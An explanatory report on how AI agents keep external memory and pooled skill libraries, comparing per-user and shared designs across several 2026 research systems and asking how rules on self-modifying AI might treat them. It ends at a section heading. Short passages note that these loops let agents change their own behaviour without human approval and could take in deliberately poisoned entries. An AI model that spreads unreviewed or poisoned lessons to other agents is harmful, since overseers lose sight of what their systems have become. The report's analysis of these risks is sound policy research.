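# Per-user memory and pooled learning in rules on self-modifying AI

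## What AI memory is and who can share it

AI memory is information that an AI agent stores outside its underlying model and reads back during later tasks. An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, calls tools such as a file system or a web browser, and uses the results to choose its next action. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare reports, and many of these agents keep notes from one job to the next. The notes can make an agent better at its work without anyone retraining the model. People who want to limit self-improving AI therefore have to decide whether keeping such notes counts as self-improvement, and whether it matters how many other people's agents can read them.

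### How a model that never changes can still improve

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. Training adjusts the weights, but developers normally leave them unchanged after release, and the model is then called a *frozen model*. According to Transformer's news feature *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists reasons developers keep models frozen: retraining needs infrastructure, new training risks overwriting old abilities, and every update calls for a new round of safety evaluation.

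Without memory, an agent would make the same mistake every month. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the manual for a service that runs agents on the company's Claude models, says that by default each session starts fresh, and whatever the agent worked out disappears when the session ends. The usual remedy is *external memory*, which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines as any store that holds knowledge and past experience outside the model's parameters, or weights. In practice, these stores are text files, database records or pieces of code.

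*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes the process as a loop. The agent reads its memory for something relevant to the task, acts with the help of what it found, and then writes to the memory in the light of how the task went. A little notation shows why this changes behaviour:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here s is the situation, M is the memory, and c is a record in the memory. μ is the chance that the agent retrieves record c, and p is the chance that the frozen model takes action a after reading c. Multiplying μ by p for each record and adding up the results gives π, the chance that the agent as a whole takes action a. Retraining would change p, but writing a note changes π by changing M and leaves p the same.

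Suppose an analyst asks an agent to prepare the monthly sales report and save it. The agent saves it in its own working folder, where she cannot find it, because her firm keeps reports in a shared finance folder. She corrects the agent. The full record of the task (her request, the agent's actions, the results from its tools, and the answer) is a *trajectory*. When the session ends, the agent reviews the trajectory and concludes that monthly reports go in the shared finance folder. It writes this short conclusion, called a *lesson*, to external memory. A month later, a new session begins with no trace of the old one. The agent searches its memory for anything about monthly reports, and the lesson is added to the model's input next to the new request. The same frozen model then saves the file in the right place.

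The agent could also store the whole routine, from pulling the figures to checking that the saved file opens, perhaps with a script attached. A stored, reusable procedure like this is called a *skill*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) divides a skill into a main instruction document, supporting resources such as templates or scripts, and conditions for when to use it. People can write skills by hand, but in the most heavily studied method, the system keeps useful trajectories, condenses them and packages the result as a skill.

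An experiment in *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles the report example. An agent scored 28.3% on a "save report" task because it lacked details such as the output path or format. Once the system had stored those details as a skill, the score was 100%. On a task that involved interpreting deadlines, the score rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. This fits the paper's explanation that notes help most when the agent lacks a piece of know-how and less when the task depends on judgement. Both tasks were custom-built to isolate known failures, so the jump to 100% demonstrates the mechanism clearly but is a poor guide to typical gains.

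Tablan and colleagues ran a larger test, on 97 simulated customer conversations at a bank. The agent attempted each task four times, and in the memory conditions it could write a lesson after each attempt. Even without memory, it could search about 700 policy documents. With Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, the success rate was 1.6 times the no-memory rate when lessons were based only on whether the attempt was right or wrong, and 2.6 times the no-memory rate when they were based on the correct sequence of actions. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. Because the agent repeated the same tasks, the result is mainly evidence that it can keep and reuse a solution, and is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

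Tablan and colleagues call this learning. The feature in Transformer says it isn't, and compares the model to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. For a rule-maker, the word probably matters less than the fact that the second report ends up in the right folder.

### Who benefits from the note

The analyst certainly does, but whether anyone else does depends on where the agent puts the note and who has access to it there. Existing systems cover a wide range. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, the manual for a popular code editor, describes notes that last for a single conversation. GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code, divides the memory of its Copilot assistant between individual users and repositories, which each hold one project's code and history. Anthropic's customers can set up a store for a person, a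 team or a whole company. SkillClaw, built by Ma and colleagues, shares skills among all its users, though their main experiment was a simulation with eight users.

| Scope | Example | Who writes | Who reads | Who can delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Session notes in Microsoft's VS Code | The agent, during the conversation | The same conversation | The user; the notes lapse anyway when the conversation ends |
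| One user | Copilot preferences, as GitHub describes them | The agent, from that user's interactions | That user's agents, across projects | The user and, on business plans, the organisation's administrators |
| One project or repository | Copilot repository facts | The agent, when it works for someone with write access to the code | Agents of everyone with access to the repository and to Copilot Memory | The repository's administrators, for everyone at once |
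| One customer organisation | A company-wide store on Anthropic's service | The agents and people whom the company allows | Every session to which the company attaches the store | The company's developers, who can change entries directly |
| Every user of the product | The shared skill library of Ma and colleagues | A central program, from all users' trajectories | Every user's agent | No user; the central program alone edits the library |

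Three terms cover most of the range from private to widely shared memory. *Per-user memory* comes from one user's sessions and is used only in that user's sessions. *Deployment memory* is shared within one bounded setting, such as a repository, a team or a customer organisation. *Pooled memory* crosses those boundaries. It comes from many users' or customers' sessions, and agents serving other people read it. At its widest, it reaches the whole *fleet*, meaning all running instances of an agent product.

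Per-user memory is not always private. On Copilot's business plans, a user's preferences belong to the organisation that pays for the licence. GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for an organization or enterprise* explains how an administrator can export or delete them, for one employee or for everybody. Colleagues don't benefit from an employee's preferences, because their agents never read them.

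Permission to read a memory is also separate from permission to write to it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a file of instructions that a company's IT department writes and every employee's coding agent loads. No agent's experience goes into that file. The same manual describes notes that the agent writes for itself, which stay with one repository. A company can combine the two arrangements. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside per-user stores that they can also change. Experience passes from one person's agent to another's only if agents can write to a store that other people's agents read, or if a program copies it across.

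Companies now sell that kind of sharing within a single customer's organization. Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, reports that Salesforce's Agent Memory captures information from interactions between agents, employees and customers. If a customer tells a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe, a marketing agent may be able to use that information later. Mistakes can also be shared. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, observes that a wrong fact in shared memory affects the whole team, whereas before it meant one person had to repeat an explanation.

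At the widest level of sharing, users need not do anything or know about the process. In SkillClaw, a central program collects trajectories from users' agents, uses them to revise the skills, and sends the revised skills to everyone's agents. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory shared between users, says that a real deployment would need to get users' consent before sharing their experience, and to let them inspect and delete what the system learned from them.

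ThoughtSpot's assistant Spotter, which answers questions about a company's data, has both personal and shared memory. According to ThoughtSpot's *Spotter personal memory*, any user can tell Spotter to remember details about themselves, such as that they head customer success for Europe or prefer tables to charts. These memories apply only to that user's sessions. The user can delete them by asking, and administrators cannot currently view them. Shared memory holds business definitions, such as that revenue excludes returns. Only users with a special permission can build it, and it applies to everyone who queries the same data. If the two conflict, personal memory takes priority.

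### What the note contains

A note's scope determines who can read it, but whether it helps them depends on its content. For example, the analyst's agent might have written, "Save her report as a PDF in the shared finance folder, then check that the file is there." The PDF format is her preference, the finance folder is a fact about her firm, and checking that a file was saved is a general procedure that would help almost anyone.

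Remembering a user's preferences can help an agent serve that user much better, but sharing them can make it serve other users worse. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, using a benchmark in which an agent has to follow coding instructions that a user gave in earlier sessions. With Gemma 4-26B, a Google model, an agent without long-term memory scored 2.1 out of 100, and one that could retrieve its own user's preferences scored 56.9. The score fell to 50.1 when the agent could also draw on reusable experience from all users and see other users' preferences as labelled hints. It was 57.6 when the researchers shared the experience but kept preferences private. Sharing both did worse than sharing experience alone on all four models tested, though on one of them it still beat using only the user's own memory.

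Their system handles the mixture by leaving a blank in the shared procedure. In the pooled version of the analyst's note, the instruction would be to save the report in the user's preferred format, and the agent would look up that format in the user's own memory.

Facts about a setting are useful to everyone in it but to few others. GitHub (2026) describes an example in which one Copilot agent, while reviewing code, notices that a project uses a fixed, date-based pattern to name its log files. A second agent follows the pattern when writing a new component, and a third uses it to find the right log while helping a developer with a fault. The same note would be wrong in another company's repository. Such facts also become outdated, so Copilot stores each one with a pointer to the supporting code, checks the pointer against the current code before using the fact, and deletes any fact unused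 for 28 days.

General procedures are useful to the most users. One skill that SkillClaw adopted on its first night has the agent confirm that an input file exists before trying to read it, which is good practice almost anywhere. But some skills depend on a particular setup. Another from the same night checks a folder called /tmp_workspace, and the "save report" fix depended partly on knowing an output path. Either would help another user only if their computer were set up the same way.

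*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues for storing memory about a particular user separately from an agent's general self-improvement memory, because different retention and privacy rules apply to it. Systems do not always keep the two separate, and a single sentence, like the analyst's, can contain all three kinds of content.

### The question for rules on self-modifying AI

A *self-modification rule* is a law, treaty clause or policy that forbids or limits AI systems changing or improving themselves. One reason for such a rule is that safety tests done before release lose their value if the system later becomes something different. In remarks at Davos quoted by Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that when models keep learning after deployment, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore." She was talking about learning in general, but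 a model with frozen weights and a growing memory seems to raise at least a mild form of the same problem, because a test with an empty memory does not cover what the agent does after a year of notes.

The obvious ways to word a rule are either too narrow or too broad. A rule that covers only changes to weights would miss everything described above, including the agent that went from 28.3% to 100% on saving a report. One that covers all memory affecting later behaviour would forbid an assistant from remembering its user's name.

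One proposed compromise would permit memory that serves one user or one deployment, and restrict memory that pools lessons across all users and instances. Supporters argue that a user's notes change only that user's agent, whereas pooled lessons could change a whole fleet of agents at once and keep changing it. Critics argue that how widely memory is shared is a poor guide to danger, since a pooled tip about file names may be harmless while one very large customer's private store may make an agent far more capable.

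## How lessons from many users become one shared library

To pool lessons, a system must turn one user's session into something another user's agent can use. Researchers at Alibaba released one such system, SkillClaw, in April 2026. It is a good example because Ma and colleagues describe every step and print the instructions for the language models that run it.

### From one session to every user's agent

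Every user's agent has access to the same skill library and loads the skills that look relevant to its task. The system records each session and uploads the record to a central server. The record includes every tool call and error message, because the final answer rarely reveals why a task went wrong, such as when an agent skipped a check halfway through.

In one of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to list everything that needs doing from recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent fetches every message in full. It also has the wrong port number for the message service and gets past the resulting failures by trial and error.

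The server groups sessions by the skill they used, regardless of user, and puts sessions that used no skill into a separate group. A language model summarises each session in 8 to 15 sentences, covering what the agent tried, where it went wrong and whether the skill helped.

Another agent, which Ma and colleagues call the evolver, reads each group and decides whether to refine the skill, create a new one or skip the group. It uses the successful sessions to work out which parts of a skill to leave alone and the failed ones to work out what to correct. It is instructed to make small edits and to consider whether the skill was at fault, since an agent may have ignored correct advice or a service may have been down. If in doubt, it is instructed to skip the group.

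In the Slack case, the refined skill has the agent scan message previews first and open only the messages that look relevant. It also includes the correct port number, so the next agent doesn't have to find it.

That night, the system runs the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from the day's sessions, in users' idle environments. A language model compares the outcomes, and the new version replaces the old one only if it did better. Every user's agent then receives the updated library for the next day.

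Ma and colleagues write the whole update as:

S′ = Φ(S, T)

The shared library is updated by S′ = Φ(S, T), where S is the current library of skills s₁ to s_M, T is the set of trajectories from all users, and S′ is the new library. Φ is the process that groups the trajectories, edits the skills and tests the edits. With per-user memory, each user u would have a separate library and update, S′_u = Φ(S_u, T_u). Pooling merges all the T_u into one T and gives everyone the same S′.

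### Why several users' sessions tell more than one user's

Suppose the analyst's routine for saving reports became a skill that everyone's agent used. The evolver can't tell from her record alone which steps depend on her firm, because her setup never changes. The skill fails at a second firm, which has no shared finance folder, but works at a third. By comparing the three histories, the evolver could learn that the folder step needs changing but the final check on the saved file doesn't.

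Ma and colleagues call this comparison a "natural ablation". In an ablation study, researchers remove one component of a system and keep everything else fixed to find out what that component does. In SkillClaw, the skill stays fixed while the users, tasks and files vary. This can reveal when a skill fails, but not whether it helped where the agent succeeded, because the agent might have managed without it. Sessions that used no skill are a poor baseline because they probably involved different tasks.

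Some evidence from another system suggests that learning from one user's history can mislead. *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) split question-answering tasks among ten clients, each standing for a separate data owner. On one dataset, Google's Gemini3-flash scored 79.2% with no skill. The average fell to 77.2% when each client developed a skill from its own data alone, and rose to 87.3% when the clients developed one together. That drop was the worst result for learning alone, which did help in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

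### What the six-day experiment found

To test SkillClaw, Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days. The users' agents worked by day on WildClawBench, a benchmark of 60 long tasks on a real Linux system, and the library changed at night. Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model, ran all the agents, wrote all the edits and judged all the tests. The paper has results for four of the benchmark's six categories. The edit counts below come from its night-by-night tables.

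| Category | Day 1 score | Day 6 score | Edits tested | Edits accepted | When the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 3 | 1 | Day 2 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 5 | 1 | Days 2 and 4 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 7 | 1 | Day 2 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 6 | 4 | Day 5 |

The validator accepted only 7 of 21 edits. About two-thirds of the total gain, summed across all four categories, came on Day 2, after it accepted one modest edit in each of three categories. In social interaction, the evolver turned a skill for summarising workplace messages into a strict sequence of steps. In both search and creative work, it added the file and folder checks described earlier. The validator rejected later, more ambitious candidates, such as a general procedure for turning documents and videos into posters and slides.

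Early gains followed by a plateau would be expected if the first night fixes the mistakes that many agents share. Lan and colleagues saw something similar as their shared skill matured. Clients disagreed on a growing share of the remaining failures, and fewer edits survived.

The later rises are harder to explain. Search went from 30.00% to 34.55% on Day 4, and safety from 24% to 32% on Day 5. The evolver had added no new skill text on the night before either rise, and the system had retested the existing library and got a higher score. Ma and colleagues attribute the search gains to a series of improvements that led up to better search planning, but the validator rejected the search-planning skill, and the score had already risen by then. Chance variation between runs seems more likely. It's also possible that the earlier safety edits did help but the first measurements didn't show it.

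If an unchanged library can score 8 points higher on a second try, some of the Day 2 gains could also be luck. Repeated runs would help settle this, but the main results include none.

The experiment also has no control group of agents that learn only from their own user. Every score is relative to Day 1, before any learning, so the gains combine what an agent could have learned alone with what it got from others. One user's failures might well have been enough to teach an agent to check that a file exists. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, define the missing quantity, which they call the collaboration gain of client k:

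CG_k = U_k(A_k⁺) − U_k(A_k^loc)

U_k is performance on that client's own tasks, A_k⁺ is the client's agent after learning with others, and A_k^loc is the same agent after learning alone. SkillClaw's main results estimate the first term but not the second. ShareMem, which presents another shared-memory system, does compare that system with per-user memory, and the next section covers the results.

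Ma and colleagues also do not describe setting aside any tasks for the final scoring. The only accepted edit in social interaction was to a skill called "03_task6", which looks like a benchmark task number. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the loop can repair known failures than that it prepares agents for new work.

### Whether the library can get worse

Ma and colleagues argue that the library "does not degrade over time" because the system accepts only improvements. That would follow if the overnight test were always accurate. But an edit passes if it raises the measured score, so a harmful edit can pass when chance error adds more to the score than the edit takes away. For example, if an edit lowers the true score by 2 points and the chance error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the edit passes about 34% of the time.

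More test runs would reduce this risk, but there are others. The system tests each skill on tasks relevant to it, so it could miss harm elsewhere, for example if agents start loading the skill for jobs it doesn't suit. The model that wrote the edit also judges it, so it may miss its own mistakes. A library can get worse without any edits, as when a service moves to a new port and a skill still lists the old one.

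Lan and colleagues make a narrower claim about their own system, which is easier to defend. They claim only that its recorded test score never falls. All ten clients test each new version on their own data, and the server publishes that version only if the combined score is no lower than before.

### Sharing edits instead of sessions

SkillClaw uploads whole sessions, which may contain customer names, confidential figures or passwords. Federated designs avoid this by having each user's system work out its own lessons and upload only those. They apply to agents the idea of federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by exchanging updates to it while keeping their data where it is.

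*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. After each task, the user's own model writes a patch containing proposed changes to skill files and a note of whether the task succeeded. A central agent reads the patches from all clients and tracks what each client can and can't yet do. It then prepares a different library for each client, adapting other clients' skills where it predicts they will help.

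They tested it with three clients on 20 families of office and data tasks, such as capacity planning and fraud detection. The baseline was agents that kept improving their skills from their own experience alone, a control that SkillClaw lacked. With three copies of the same model, sharing raised the average success rate from 37.4% to 45.8%. With three different models, the average gain was 5.8 points, and when the clients also ran different agent software, it was 4.8 points. The paper's headline gain of 44.4 points comes from one model on one task family, where it solved eight of nine tasks instead of four.

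On five of the families, Yang and colleagues also gave every client the same library, as SkillClaw does. The figures below are success rates on the 41 tasks in those families. The first column is calculated from their scores for each family.

| Client's model | Own experience only | One library for all | A library adapted to each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 48.8% | 48.8% | 58.5% |
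| GLM-5 | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.0% | 43.9% | 56.1% |

Using a single library led to zero to three more solved tasks than using a client's own experience, and using adapted libraries led to four to seven more. Much of the benefit seems to have come from adapting the lessons to each recipient. However, FederatedSkill's average gain over learning alone was larger on these five families, at about 14 points, than on all 20, where it was less than 6.

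These numbers are also less certain than they look. The researchers repeated only the baseline, two to four times per model, and compared it with the original FederatedSkill scores. A note on data transfer mentions "the run that supplied the best performing cell", which suggests some scores may be the best of several attempts.

Shared lessons helped the Kimi agent in one logged case and hurt it in another. In a capacity-planning task, the agent had to split a combined figure of 598.24 into overdue work and new demand. When it learned alone, it entered the whole figure as overdue work and then added the demand of 98.24 again. With shared skills, the same model subtracted the demand first, following a rule that the Qwen client had worked out several rounds earlier. In a different task family, the Kimi agent received a peer's table of field names for four kinds of data. The table didn't cover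 data-centre hardware, and when a task on that subject came up, the agent used generic names and failed. The Qwen agent, which had never received the table, read the correct names in the task and succeeded.

FedSkillGit takes a more uniform approach, in which clients upload small edits to one common skill. Before each upload, a language model removes private details and a second check searches for known private values. Three of the ten clients contribute in each round. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the common skill beat learning alone, by 1.6 to 10.1 points (4.3 on average). With sessions kept private, the median result was only 0.8 points below what Lan and colleagues got by pooling the raw data. The tasks were answering questions about text, documents and mathematics, which is quite different from the long jobs that agents do at work.

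Both systems still produce pooled memory. The sessions stay with the client, but the lessons travel.

### Rules for what may enter the library

SkillClaw lets any session prompt an edit and then tests the result. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts which experience can prompt an edit. The system splits each trajectory into subtasks, each with one goal and at most one skill. It then judges whether each subtask succeeded and whether the outcome was due to the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or the scoring. Only a successful subtask in which the agent discovered something reusable can change the library. The system keeps failures on record for diagnosis. For example, a workaround that an agent finds for a broken installer can enter the library, but a failed installation adds nothing to it.

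Because of this caution, the library can't add a lesson from a failure until some agent finds an answer, but it also appears to collect fewer bad lessons. Liu and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on two coding benchmarks, starting from an empty library that grew as the agent worked. In every test, the agent scored higher with SkillsVote than without skills, by between 0.9 and 2.7 points. A simpler method, which turned completed sessions into skills without checking what caused the success, did about as well in some tests. But with GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, the simpler method lowered the agent's scores on the two benchmarks by 1.0 and 2.6 points, while SkillsVote raised them by 0.9 and 1.2.

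Even with admission rules, SkillsVote's success rate with GPT-5.2 on the hardest command-line tasks fell from 40.7% to 34.0%. A good skill can also hurt performance if an agent reads it during the wrong task, so SkillsVote has a separate agent choose which skills to show before work begins. On a set of hard tasks, showing the whole library gained 3.3 points from tasks that improved and lost 6.7 from tasks that got worse. With selection, the gain and the loss were both 6.0 points.

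The lessons in these tests came from a single stream of benchmark tasks, so the tests provide evidence about how to keep a library clean but little evidence about what other users' experience adds.

### Where people could review the lessons

None of the four designs requires a person to approve a lesson before other agents use it. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage: "The only human input is normal agent usage." But skills are readable text, and someone could check them at several points.

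| Point in the loop | What a person could check | What happens in these designs |
|---|---|---|
| Before upload | Whether the material is private | SkillClaw uploads sessions automatically. FederatedSkill's patches are readable, but nobody has to read them. FedSkillGit uses automatic filters. |
| When the system drafts an edit | Whether the evidence supports the lesson and whether it applies to other users | Language models decide in all four designs. |
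| After testing, before release | Whether the test was fair and whether everyone should get the edit | In SkillClaw a model compares results, and in FedSkillGit the clients' scores decide. FederatedSkill and SkillsVote rely mainly on whether the work behind the edit succeeded. |
| After release | Which edit caused a problem and how to undo it | SkillClaw can keep old versions with the reasons for each change. FederatedSkill logs the source of each change. |

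Users are well placed to spot private material before upload, but they can't easily tell whether a lesson would help strangers. A reviewer who sees the finished edit, its evidence and its test results can judge that better, and there is much less to read at that stage. In the SkillClaw experiment, a reviewer would have had seven accepted edits to read in six days. A real service would produce far more, but the total should grow with the number of skills in use, and more slowly than the number of sessions.

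A reviewer might have noticed that the table of field names covered only four kinds of data. Deliberately poisoned entries, which a later section discusses, could be harder to catch. Yang and colleagues assume that all of FederatedSkill's clients are honest. Lan and colleagues mention review and tools for tracing edits as possible extensions of their system.

Review would slow the loop down, which matters more if a library needs to change often. Liu and colleagues also tested libraries that they built in advance and then froze, which someone could review once before release. A frozen library built from an earlier set of similar command-line tasks raised the three models' scores by 7.8, 5.8 and 1.4 points, while the library that kept changing during the test raised them by 2.6, 1.1 and 0.9. The frozen library had a head start on related tasks and the other began empty, so the comparison isn't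 quite fair. Still, it suggests that a company could get much of the benefit from periodic, reviewed releases, at least where the work doesn't change quickly.

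## How much sharing adds to a user's own memory

If a rule allowed per-user memory but restricted pooled memory, users would lose the collaboration gain, the extra performance that comes from learning with others instead of alone. Hu and colleagues measured this gain by comparing their system, ShareMem, with memory drawn only from each user's own sessions. Sharing added roughly 0 to 4 percentage points. In web navigation, it helped most when the user's own agent had no experience of the website, and it stopped helping once the agent had some.

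### Five kinds of memory compared

ShareMem gives each user's agent two private stores, one for the user's preferences and one for reusable procedures from past tasks. After a task, a language model updates the user's own procedures, then checks whether the same changes would improve a pool of procedures that all users' agents can read. For each new task, the system ranks the user's own and pooled procedures together and gives the agent the five that fit best. An agent without the pool can also receive five, so the gain should come from better procedures rather than more of them.

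Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with four alternatives: no long-term memory, the user's preferences only, the user's preferences and procedures, and everyone's preferences and procedures. They used four models, all small or fast rather than their makers' strongest. The collaboration gain is ShareMem's score minus the score with only the user's own preferences and procedures. Both setups manage the user's own notes the same way, so better note-taking can't explain the difference.

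The researchers used three benchmarks. In Mind2Web, an agent must pick the right element and action at each step on recorded pages from real websites. They divided these tasks among 20 simulated users and built the memory in advance from human demonstrations. In VitaBench 2.0, agents order deliveries, book travel and arrange other services for 56 simulated users whose preferences change over time. These agents start with no procedures and learn only from tasks they complete in full. MemoryCode is the coding benchmark from the first section, in which agents must follow instructions from earlier sessions.

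The table gives the average score over the four models, calculated from the paper's figures for each. Mind2Web has no user preferences, so two of its cells are empty.

| Benchmark | No memory | Own preferences | Own preferences and procedures | Everything shared | Procedures shared, preferences private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (Mind2Web) | 36.0 | – | 43.3 | – | 46.5 |
| Services (VitaBench 2.0) | 7.1 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
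| Coding (MemoryCode) | 1.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 68.6 |

ShareMem beat the user's own memory in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain ranged from 2.35 to 4.10 points in web navigation and from 1.25 to 2.46 in services, where it averaged about 1.8. In coding, it ranged from 2.91 points with Qwen 3.6-27B to 0.16 with DeepSeek v4-flash.

A user's own memory raised scores more than sharing did. In web navigation, it raised the average score by 7.3 points, and sharing added another 3.2. In services, the figures were 15.4 and 1.8, and nearly all of the 15.4 came from preferences. MemoryCode is an extreme case, because no agent can follow a user's coding instructions without knowing them.

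Sharing did less for reliability than for average success. The researchers ran each service task three times. With Qwen, the share of tasks that the agent completed all three times rose from 9.3% to 11.3%. With Gemini 3 Flash, that share fell from 5.1% to 4.9%, even though the average success rate rose.

Hu and colleagues also tried giving the agent more of its own user's memory. In one coding test with Qwen, they gave the agent all of its user's instructions at once, instead of letting it look up ten at a time. This beat ShareMem by 3.2 points, more than the 2.9 points that sharing had added. In the service tasks, giving the agent the user's full history also beat ShareMem. A company that could not pool lessons might recover some of the loss by showing each agent more of its own user's history. That would cost more per task, and a long-standing user's history might not fit in the model's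 input.

### Sharing helps where a user's own experience runs out

The main web-navigation test favours sharing because all the demonstrations for a given website belonged to one user and all the test tasks for it belonged to another. An agent's own memory therefore never covered the website it was working on. In further tests with Qwen, Hu and colleagues kept the same demonstrations and test tasks but divided them among the users in two other ways. They measured *local coverage*, the share of a user's tasks for which that user's own memory already holds relevant experience, which here meant experience of the same website.

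| How the researchers divided the tasks | Local coverage | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| A website's demonstrations to one user, its test tasks to another | 0% | +4.10 points |
| At random | 49.6% | +1.30 points |
| Each website's tasks spread evenly over the users | 98.8% | −0.13 points |

The gain shrank in this order in each of three repeats. It also shrank faster than one might expect. If sharing added 4.10 points on uncovered tasks and nothing on covered ones, the average gain at local coverage c would be:

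gain(c) = (1 − c) × 4.10

At 49.6% coverage, this gives an expected gain of 2.07 points, but the measured gain was 1.30. One possible reason is that an agent with a wider mix of past tasks has more often seen a similar website, even if it hasn't seen the same one. With only three repeats, the shortfall could also be due to chance.

For the analyst whose agent saves monthly reports, that job is a covered task from the second month on, so other people's lessons about it would add little. But if she files a claim on an insurer's website for the first time, a stranger's agent may already have stored how to complete the form. A new user has no covered tasks at all. Restricting pooled memory would therefore hurt beginners and people with varied or unusual work the most. Deployment memory could make up for part of this loss, because a team of fifty analysts covers more tasks than any one of them,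 but Hu and colleagues did not test sharing within a team.

Results from Yang and colleagues, who built FederatedSkill, suggest that coverage should count only the tasks an agent has solved, not every task it has tried. Their clients all worked through the same families of tasks, so each had its own experience of a family after the first round, yet sharing still helped. An agent that keeps failing has no working procedure to store, but another client's success can supply one. The model's own ability limited the benefit, however. With three identical clients, sharing made no difference in eight of the 20 families, because the agents solved nothing in six of them and everything in the other two.

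FederatedSkill's gain also combines the effects of sharing and better editing, because only the sharing clients had the server's agent to tidy their libraries. The tidying probably also explains much of why those clients spent 7% to 24% less per attempt. Yang and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to smaller libraries, and two of the three models kept accumulating overlapping skills when they learned alone. A company could tidy one user's library in the same way without sharing anything. The figures also appear to leave out the cost of the server's agent.

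### When other users' lessons make an agent worse

The fall in Gemma's coding score when users shared their preferences, described in the first section, was part of a wider pattern. Averaged over the four models, coding scores were 2.9 points lower with everything shared than with the user's own memory, and about the same as with preferences alone. In services, sharing everything scored slightly higher on average than the user's own memory, but lower than ShareMem with every model.

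This happened despite several safeguards. The agent received up to ten preferences at a time, and the system normally reserved at least seven of those places for the user's own preferences. It labelled the others by source and told the agent to treat them as weak hints. When Hu and colleagues removed the reserved places, on average fewer than two of the ten preferences were the user's own, and scores fell.

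They had a model search the failed tasks for cases where an agent had applied another user's preference, and counted a case only if the model reached the same verdict three times. In one case, a user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot because another user had once done so. In another, the agent paid for a business-class flight to Seoul when the task required economy. The check confirmed misuse in about 3.4% of failed tasks on each benchmark, and in 10.7% of failed tasks when Gemma 4-26B was coding.

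These cases seem to explain only part of the damage. Gemini's coding score was 6.0 points lower with everything shared than with ShareMem, but the check confirmed misuse in 15 of Gemini's 1,227 failed tasks. Even if the agent had lost its whole score on each of those 15 tasks because of misuse, the average would have dropped by only about 1 point. The check may have missed some cases. Another likely cause is that other people's preferences took places that the user's own would have filled.

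Poor procedures are a more serious problem for pooling, because a company can't avoid them by keeping preferences private. In the main web-navigation test, the procedures came from demonstrations by people who had done the tasks correctly. Hu and colleagues replaced these demonstrations in stages with recordings of an agent attempting the same tasks, including its mistakes. The scores below are for Qwen with no local coverage, and the first row differs slightly from the main result for the same arrangement.

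| Share of human demonstrations | User's own memory | ShareMem | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.9% | 46.6% | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 41.7% | 44.1% | 2.4 points |
| 0% | 40.4% | 40.7% | 0.3 points |

Real pooled memory would consist mostly of records of what agents did, so the bottom row is closer to practice than the top one. In the bottom row, sharing added almost nothing, even though no user's own memory covered the website.

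Filtering the recordings helps. In a further test, agents started with empty memories and stored a task only if they got enough of its steps right. Sharing added 0.7 points when the threshold was 50% of steps, and 2.8 points when it was 90%. Part of the rise from 0.7 to 2.8 came from the user's own memory getting worse, because few tasks passed the stricter filter. The best score with sharing was 39.0%, only about 2 points above what the same model scored in the main test with no memory. The filter also relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a company would not have for its customers' tasks.

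The service benchmark is probably the most realistic of the three, since its agents learned from their own work as they went. Its gain of about 1.8 points also depended on an answer key, because a task entered memory only if the benchmark's grader gave it full marks.

A bigger pool did not help either. In coding, careful editing reduced the lessons from sets of 20 users to 40, 17 and 1 procedures. When the researchers let new lessons accumulate instead, each pool grew to more than 460 entries, and scores were 1.2 to 6.6 points lower. That version also did not use existing lessons when writing new ones, so size may not be the only cause.

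Even a good procedure can be wrong for the agent that receives it. In *P-FedSkill*, Lin, Ji and Ji (2026) tested skill sharing among five clients on simulated customer service. On airline tasks divided evenly among the clients, the methods from FederatedSkill and FedSkillGit both scored 46.7%, while the same model with no skills scored 53.3%. All the airline scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a test of only 15 tasks, so the difference may be a single task. In the other five tests, the two methods did better than no skills in seven of the ten comparisons.

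The method that Lin and colleagues propose scored 66.7% on the same airline tasks. It estimates how well each skill works for each client, starting from other clients' results and giving more weight to the client's own as they come in:

μ = (8p + n⁺) / (8 + n)

Here p is the skill's success rate at other clients, n is the number of times this client has used it with a known result, n⁺ is how many of those uses succeeded, and μ is the estimated success rate. The 8 is a setting the researchers chose. After two uses, other clients' results make up 80% of the estimate, and after 32 uses they make up 20%. The method then lowers the estimate if it is uncertain, and adds a score for how closely the skill matches the client's tasks. The formula fits the finding on local coverage, because other people's evidence matters most to someone with little of their own. But Lin and colleagues did not test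 their method with each client learning alone, so their results don't give a collaboration gain.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

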